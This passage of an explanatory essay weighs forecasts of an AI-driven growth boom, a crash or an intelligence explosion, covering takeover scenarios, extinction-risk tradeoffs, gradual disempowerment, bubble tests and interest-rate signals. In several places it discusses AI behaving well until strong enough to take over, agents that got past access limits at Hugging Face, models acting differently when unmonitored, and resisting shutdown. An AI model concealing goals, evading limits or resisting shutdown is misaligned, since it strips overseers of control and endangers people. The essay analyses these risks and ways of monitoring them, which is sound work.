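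He gives two main reasons. Regulation and habit keep new technology out of large industries such as housing and medicine, so even a very capable AI might not change them for years. And an AI that wanted to take over would have good reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win. Humanity might then die within days, and statisticians publish quarterly output figures about a month after each quarter ends, so the last report could show growth of 3%.

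Christiano expects AI to advance more gradually, because before anyone builds an AI that can take over the world, someone will probably build a slightly less capable one that is still extremely useful. Companies will then put it to work. He predicted that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one. That four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which would be hard to miss.

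The disagreement is about how much economic use people make of AI systems just below the dangerous level. So far, AI research at Anthropic has sped up considerably while world output has grown at its usual rate. This fits Yudkowsky's forecast and the view that AI will change the economy slowly and safely equally well. Several years of growth near 19% with AI still under control would count strongly against Yudkowsky's account of the path, though not against the danger itself.

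Researchers can get more direct evidence about the danger by testing whether models behave differently when their inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring them, and whether dangerous abilities appear gradually or all at once. If methods for detecting hidden goals reliably found goals that researchers had planted, a takeover without warning would become less plausible.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

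If AI can bring both great wealth and extinction, a society has to decide how much risk of extinction to accept for the wealth. In a 2024 article, *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones considers an advanced AI that raises consumption by 10% each year it runs but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People can switch it off at any time and keep the living standards they have reached. Jones explains in *AI and Economic Growth* that living standards depend on the total number of ideas ever invented, and those ideas would outlast the AI.

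Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running AI for a little longer is worthwhile as long as

growth rate > yearly risk of extinction × v

Jones sets v at 6 for today's Americans, based on how much they pay to avoid small risks of death. The left side is 10% and the right side is 1% × 6 = 6%, so society should start. As people grow richer, v rises, because an extra dollar matters less to them and being alive matters more. Society should stop when v reaches 10.

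The stopping date depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number written here as θ (theta). If θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If θ is 2 or 3, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

| θ | v when consumption is c times today's | Years of running AI | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Total chance of extinction |
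|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

So two societies that agree about the technology can reach opposite policies, with one accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich and the other stopping within five years. The best policy also depends heavily on the yearly risk. At 2%, none of these societies should start, since 2% × 6 is more than 10%. At 0.5%, a society with θ of 1 should run AI for 140 years and accept a total risk of about 50%.

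Depending on θ, even infinite consumption can justify only a small risk of extinction. Suppose a single gamble leads to one or the other. With θ at 1, people should accept any risk of extinction short of certainty. With θ at 2, infinite consumption raises wellbeing by at most a sixth, so they should accept no more than a 14% risk. With θ at 3, the limit is about 8%.

Longer lives can justify more risk than higher consumption can. Jones also considers an AI that cures diseases. People who care only about their own survival would see dying from AI as no worse than dying from cancer. If the AI cut their yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, and they discounted future years by 1% a year, they would accept up to a 25% risk of extinction even if consumption never rose.

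That last assumption is easy to criticize, since extinction also ends everything people hope to leave behind. The example also compares AI with staying at today's living standards forever, but at the Dallas Fed's growth rate of 1.9% a year, people would become 55 times as rich in about 210 years without AI's risk. A society that cares about its descendants has much less reason to take that risk to get there in 40 years.

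The example also leaves out the option of making AI safer before using it. If a ten-year delay halved the yearly risk, waiting could be better than starting now or never starting. And the example treats society as one person. If most of the gains went to owners while workers lost pay, as in the Citrini scenario, workers would bear the same risk of death for little or no benefit.

Nobody has measured the risk itself. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of computer scientists put the chance of a catastrophic outcome such as extinction at 10% or more, although about two thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Chen cites a median estimate of about 5%. If success brought infinite wealth, a 5% risk would fall within all three limits above, but a 10% risk would be too high if θ is 3. These estimates are opinions about an event with no precedent, so the calculation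 is better for showing what people disagree about than for setting policy.

### Doubts about a sudden loss of control

Many experts expect neither a boom nor a catastrophe. Money and Banking reports that a panel of several hundred experts most often compared AI's importance to that of electricity and the car, and gave it roughly a one-in-three chance of mattering as much as the printing press.

Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* a "work of fiction". Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, points to "enormous inertia in the real world". Andrea Castagna, a policy researcher, says a superintelligent military computer would not automatically fit into strategic plans that officials have written over 20 years.

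Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a fuller case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread over decades, because organisations have to change how they work and learn where the technology fails. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a clever system can do little harm without access to money, machines and networks. People can limit that access with audits, monitoring and automatic shutdowns, as they do with other dangerous technologies.

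Inertia is a strong reason to expect slow adoption, but it protects less against systems that act without permission. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got past their access limits without waiting for anyone to adopt them, though they could not stop OpenAI from pausing its training. The sceptics' case would be stronger if monitoring kept catching such behaviour early as models improved, and weaker if agents increasingly got around their limits or resisted being switched off.

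### A slow loss of human influence

People could also lose control without a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create and share it. If AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, each institution has less reason to respond to what people want.

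People could lose their influence over the economy and government even if no AI system plots against them. A company lets AI make its decisions because its competitors do. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies worries more about keeping them than about satisfying voters. Those companies then influence the laws, and AI-written media influences what voters ask for. Each step looks reasonable, and output may grow throughout. By the time people want to change course, striking, withholding taxes or voting may no longer have any effect.

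The argument exposes a gap in the economists' replies to Citrini Research, because redistribution can replace lost wages only if governments keep choosing to redistribute. Workers can usually defend their share by refusing to work, but people who live on state payments don't have that leverage. Some oil-rich states are a partial comparison, because oil money lets their rulers depend little on taxpayers and often ignore them.

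Norway is a counterexample, since it is rich in oil and thoroughly democratic. Pensioners are another. Most don't work, but they vote in large numbers, and politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. This suggests that firmly established rights can survive the loss of economic leverage, though workers who expect to retire one day also have a reason to protect pensions. Nobody knows whether such rights would last if almost everyone depended on the state.

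A slow loss of human influence would leave more evidence than a sudden takeover. Labour's share of income would fall for many years, and governments would collect a smaller share of their revenue from taxes on wages. Researchers could also record how often managers and officials overrule an AI's recommendations, and whether those who do so lose business or office. If people rarely overruled the AI because they feared such losses, they would already have lost much of their control, whereas people who followed its advice because it was good could still take back the decision.

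## Whether an explosion or a crash can be seen coming

A slow loss of human influence would leave years of evidence, but an intelligence explosion or a crash could be over within months. A useful warning has to arrive early enough to act on, and warnings can't be so frequent that people ignore them. False alarms are a bigger problem when the event is rare. If a crash begins in one year out of 20, a method that catches 95% of crashes but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other years will be wrong half the times it raises an alarm.

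### When improvements arrive at random

The equation for automated AI research gives a single date for the singularity because it models progress as smooth. Li and colleagues instead model improvements as arriving one at a time, after random waits. Each improvement multiplies capability by the same factor, and the average wait shrinks as capability grows. With a growth exponent of 1.39 and software initially doubling about every 4.5 months, capability in the smooth equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months. In the random version, the date depends on chance and on the size of the improvements.

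| Size of each improvement | Average date | 90% range | Chance of arriving within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | Almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

When progress depends on a few breakthroughs, one long wait can delay everything by a year, whereas the short and long waits between many small steps cancel out.

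As the date gets closer, the forecast range narrows in months but not relative to the time left. This is because after each improvement the process starts again from a higher level and runs faster, but is otherwise the same. If each improvement doubles the level, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. At a doubling time of one month, that means about four months left, with a range of about two to seven.

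Suppose a safety measure takes a year to prepare, and planners want a 95% chance of having it ready in time. Li and colleagues calculate that work must begin while the doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In their example, the doubling time is already 4.5 months on the day AI takes over all AI research, so starting then would be too late.

These ranges assume that the forecaster knows the growth exponent. If the exponent might be barely above 1, the average waiting time becomes infinite, even among cases where the singularity is certain to come. The forecaster can then give a meaningful median date but not an expected date.

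### How soon an observer could notice

Li and colleagues also ask how many improvements an observer must see to tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. They allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real acceleration. The number needed is approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here z is 1.645 for a 5% error, and ℓ is the amount each improvement adds to the logarithm of the rate at which improvements arrive. If p is the growth exponent and h is the size of an improvement, then ℓ = (p − 1) × ln(1 + h).

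The formula comes from adding up the evidence from each waiting time. After k improvements, the logarithm of the rate has risen by kℓ, and the next waiting time adds evidence proportional to (kℓ)². Over n improvements, the total is about ℓ²n³/3. Keeping both errors at the chosen level requires a total of 4z², so n must be about (12z²/ℓ²)^(1/3).

For improvements of 10% and a growth exponent of 1.39, ℓ is 0.39 × ln 1.1, or 0.0372. The formula gives 3.19 × 8.98 = 28.6, so the observer needs 29 improvements, by which point capability has risen about 16-fold. The formula is exact only for very small improvements. Li and colleagues' exact calculation gives 30 improvements and a 17-fold rise, at which point progress is about three times as fast as at the start.

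| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Rise in capability by then | Average time elapsed | Time left (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 9.4–10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 months | 4.4–6.9 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 months | 0.9–2.8 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 months | 2–19 days |

This calculation assumes an observer better placed than any real one, who sees every improvement and knows the starting rate and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. It also assumes that the acceleration begins with the first observation and that the observer decides only once. Someone who didn't know the starting rate would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues haven't proved this. In the 10% case, that is about 46 improvements and an 80-fold rise. An observer who checked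 again after every improvement would raise false alarms more often than the stated 5%.

It is also unclear what counts as an improvement. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, and three were removed a day later because of a sign error. Someone monitoring progress by counting manuscripts would have had to revise the count, and still wouldn't know which manuscripts made AI research faster.

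The size of an improvement has no direct counterpart in real data, so none of these times is a forecast. But a real monitor might do better than the table, because it could have information that the model leaves out, such as a company's training plans.

### Sornette's formula for dating crashes

The physicist Didier Sornette applies a similar idea to share prices. In a bubble, traders copy each other and rising prices attract more buyers, so the price can grow faster than exponentially. Sornette's formula adds swings that get shorter as a critical date, T, approaches:

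log price = a − b × (T − t)^m × [1 + c × cos(w × log(T − t) + f)]

With m between 0 and 1, the price climbs ever more steeply as T approaches but stays finite at T. The cosine is called log-periodic because its swings are evenly spaced in the logarithm of the time left until T. In ordinary time, each swing is shorter than the last by the same ratio, which can be used to calculate T.

Suppose a share index has temporary lows in months 0, 8 and 12. The second gap is half the first. If the gaps keep halving, the lows converge on month 16, which is the forecast critical date. If the third low had come in month 13 instead, each gap would be 5/8 of the one before, and the critical date would be about month 21. A one-month change in a single low therefore shifts the forecast by more than five months. Sornette and Anders Johansen had the same problem in 2001, when fits to population and share prices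 gave singularity dates decades apart.

In *Predictability of catastrophic events*, Sornette reports signs of an approaching critical date years before the crashes of 1929 and 1987. A systematic search also identified May 1962, when the US market fell 12% in two weeks, and he tentatively linked later data to the turmoil of October 1997. For at least the first three cases, the researchers already knew when the market had fallen. The same pattern could also have appeared before many dates when no crash occurred, so these successes alone don't give an error rate.

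Other researchers disputed some of the cases. In 1999 Laurent Laloux, Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, who had worked with Sornette and Johansen on one of the first papers about the method, and colleagues argued that the fall of October 1997 did not look like the end of a series of ever-closer lows. In 2001 the economist James Feigenbaum examined changes in the S&P 500 before the 1987 crash and found that the swings were not statistically significant once he left out the final year. If so, the method gave little reliable warning until the crash was less than a year away.

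The theory is also hard to refute. The critical date, T, is only the most likely time for a crash, which can come earlier or not at all, so a month without a crash after T isn't strong evidence against the theory.

Log-periodic swings would be of little use for dating an intelligence explosion. Li and colleagues' random process has such swings, but their strength is about three parts in a million billion when each improvement doubles the speed of progress. They reach 11% only if each improvement makes progress ten times as fast.

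### Bubble tests on AI shares

Researchers seem to have published few, if any, log-periodic forecasts for AI shares in 2025 and 2026, so the sell-off of autumn 2026 can't settle the argument about the method. They have used another kind of test, which checks whether price rises are self-reinforcing. In an explosive episode, a high price today makes tomorrow's percentage rise larger, which doesn't happen when a price follows a random path.

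*Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) applied a version of this test to 12 large technology and chip companies. It dated a bubble in Nvidia from November 2023 to September 2024, and bubbles in the chipmakers TSMC and Micron that began in September and October 2025 and were still under way when the paper appeared in April 2026. The main index of chip shares peaked in June and had fallen more than 43% by late November. If TSMC and Micron followed the index, the warning was right, but an investor who sold when their bubbles began sold eight or nine months before the peak. The Nvidia bubble, by the paper's dating, ended two years before the company's shares lost almost half their value.

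A similar test on a whole index gives a different result. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) used monthly, inflation-adjusted Nasdaq prices since 1975 and found no explosive episode between 2020 and 2025, although the index nearly doubled between October 2022 and early 2025. Both results can be right, since a few chip shares may behave explosively while the effect is lost in an average with hundreds of other companies. But they would have led to opposite decisions, and *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) concludes that no single test can settle whether AI is a bubble. Even a correct result shows only that prices are rising explosively, not when they will fall.

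### Slower recovery before a tipping point

Many systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. Scientists call this critical slowing down. The rate at which such a system returns to its normal state approaches zero near the tipping point.

Researchers can measure the recovery rate, s, without causing a shock, because small disturbances happen all the time. If recovery is slow, each observation resembles the one before, and the effects of successive disturbances accumulate. With monthly data, the correlation between neighbouring observations is e^(−s), and the variance is proportional to 1/s. If s falls from 0.5 to 0.05 a month, the time needed to recover halfway rises from six weeks to 14 months, the correlation rises from 0.61 to 0.95, and the variance grows tenfold.

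The method has worked in controlled experiments. In 2012 Lei Dai, Jeff Gore and colleagues diluted yeast populations every day. The yeast cells depend on each other to break down sugar, so a population that becomes too sparse collapses. As the researchers increased the dilution, the populations took longer to recover and their size varied more. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues slowly added predatory fish to a small American lake and found statistical warnings more than a year before its food web had finished changing. Both teams knew which change they were causing and measured the system often.

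Elsewhere, critical slowing down has both given false alarms and missed abrupt changes. Till Wagner and Ian Eisenman found it in a climate model in which summer sea ice disappears gradually, without any tipping point. *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) did not find it before seizures.

The evidence from financial markets is contradictory. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues examined three American and two European share markets over the past century and found no critical slowing down before major crashes, though prices became more variable. Kozłowska, Gubiec and colleagues (2014) report in *Empirical symptoms of catastrophic bifurcation transitions on financial markets* that they detected slowing down around the global financial crisis. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) compares seven cryptocurrency market crashes and finds that the warning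 signals differed from one to the next.

Researchers disagree about how volatility changes before a crash. Guttal's group found that it rose, while *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as often stable or falling before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. An investor can't use volatility as a warning without knowing which change to look for. *Mastering Uncertainty* also states that such signals can't predict exactly when a crash will happen.

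Guttal's group suggests that the signal was missing because a large enough shock, such as a sudden tightening of credit, can crash a market that still recovers quickly from small shocks. Critical slowing down can warn only of crashes that come from a gradual loss of stability.

The method may suit the feedback loop in AI research better than share prices. On Cunningham and colleagues' rough numbers, each extra point of AI capability leads to about 0.6 more, so the added gain falls to a tenth of the first after about five rounds. If each point led to 0.9 more, that would take about 22 rounds. A company could therefore give one research team a one-time increase in computing power and measure how long further gains continue. If they lasted longer with each new model, the loop would be getting closer to sustaining itself. The company would need a good comparison group, because so much else changes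 at the same time.

### What interest rates can reveal

The bond market might show whether investors expect AI to transform the world. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that expecting either explosive growth or extinction would raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer in 20 years, or dead, have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer more interest to attract money.

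In the simplest version,

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × growth rate of consumption

where θ again measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose θ is 1, impatience is 1% a year and consumption grows by 2% a year. The real rate is then 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30% a year, it would be about 31%.

Investors are more likely to see explosive growth as one possibility among several, which makes the effect much smaller. If they give a 20% chance that growth will jump to 30% a year ten years from now, the rate on a 30-year bond rises by only about 0.74 percentage points. The bond loses about a fifth of its value because, in the explosive case, its holders will be so rich that the repayment hardly matters to them. A 20% chance of extinction ten years from now would change the bond's value and rate by about the same amounts, so the test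 can't distinguish explosive growth from extinction.

Share prices don't solve this problem. Good AI could raise profits, but Chow and colleagues point out that higher interest rates would make those future profits worth less today. Fear of extinction would also push share prices down.

Chow and colleagues support their argument with data from inflation-protected bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found similar results with inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low when they first presented the argument online, so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the market was badly wrong.

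Rates are much higher now. On 23 November 2026, US inflation-protected bonds had real yields of 2.58% over five years, 2.78% over ten and 3.19% over 30, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026). The ten-year yield had risen by about one percentage point in a year. Four days earlier, the US Treasury had sold ten-year bonds at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026).

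The gap between the 30-year and five-year rates is 0.61 points. If AI explained all of it, the assumptions above would imply roughly a 17% chance of explosive growth or extinction after about ten years. But lenders usually want extra interest on longer loans, so the true figure is probably lower.

Rates can also be high for more ordinary reasons. In late November, traders saw a 95% chance that the US central bank would raise rates in December. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) explains that borrowing to build data centres pushes rates up, although weaker housing investment had so far offset this. The upward pressure comes from present spending and would occur even if nobody expected explosive growth.

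In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) blames government deficits, rather than AI, for the recent rise in long-term interest rates. AI shares fell sharply in the first week of November, partly because investors feared tighter rules on data centres, but long-term rates hardly moved. Brooks argues that rates should have fallen if AI construction had been driving them up. This test covers only one week and concerns borrowing for data centres more than beliefs about growth in the 2040s. Still, it is evidence against treating the recent rise in rates as a sign of AI optimism.

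*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tested this more directly by examining US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI earlier. So bond investors apparently respond to AI news, but in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues' argument suggests.

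In the simplest model, a typical release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Andrews and Farboodi also list explanations that fit with optimism about growth. AI may move wealth to rich households that save more, which increases demand for safe bonds, or it may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

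Several objections concern the theory itself. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. People who expect ten times as much of today's goods may stop saving, but people who expect to be able to buy 30 more years of healthy life may save more. Those who fear extinction may also keep saving, because money is useful to them only if they survive. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) shows that competition for wealth could also raise rates substantially. If wealth at the time AI arrives determines how much AI labour each household controls, households will compete for wealth beforehand.

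The test has also pointed to fast growth that never came. The ten-year real yield reached a record 4.41% in January 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, but the next decade brought two recessions and slow growth. High real rates are therefore weak evidence that explosive growth is coming. Given Andrews and Farboodi's results, low rates are also weak evidence that investors don't expect it.

### The indicators to watch first

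Some indicators could separate the forecasts within months. The table shows what each would help to decide and who has the data.

| Indicator | What it would help to decide | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Spending plans of the large cloud companies | Whether an investment crash has begun | Public every quarter |
| Cost of insuring AI companies' debt | Whether lenders expect defaults | Public, changes daily |
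| Profit margins on selling AI | Whether revenue can pay for the data centres | AI companies; public if their shares are listed |
| Test scores of unreleased models | Whether AI progress is still speeding up | AI companies |
| Progress with staff and computing power held fixed | Whether the feedback loop sustains itself | AI companies, if they run the experiment |
| Share of research work that still needs people | Whether automation gains will soon run out | AI companies |
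| Attempts by AI agents to get around their limits | Whether control is weakening | AI companies |

The earliest evidence about a crash should come in late January and early February 2027, when the large cloud companies usually announce their spending plans for the year. A large cut would support Capital Economics' forecast that the bubble will begin to burst in 2027. Official US figures take longer to appear. Econbrowser's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (2026) shows that investment in information equipment and software was still growing in the third quarter of 2026, while other business investment was below its recent peak. It also predicts that AI spending will react more strongly to interest rates as companies rely more on debt. If the central bank raises rates in December, that prediction can be tested in the first half of 2027.

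The pace of progress over the next few models would be the most informative evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is coming. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, which fits both a single jump and the start of a continuing acceleration. If the pace stays near twice the old rate through the middle of 2027, a single jump becomes more likely. If it reaches three or four times the old rate without a matching increase in computing power, the case for a self-sustaining loop becomes much stronger. A smaller change would prove little, because reasonable analyses of the existing data already gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate.

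Measures of activity are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 days of coding-agent work for each day of human work. That figure could triple because the agents became better researchers, or because OpenAI bought more chips and let the agents run longer.

Outsiders will therefore probably get better warning of a crash than of an intelligence explosion. Lenders and shareholders can demand financial figures, and Anthropic has had to publish regular accounts since its shares were listed in November. No comparable rule requires AI companies to disclose how fast their unreleased models are improving. METR saw Anthropic's figures on this only because the company agreed to show them.
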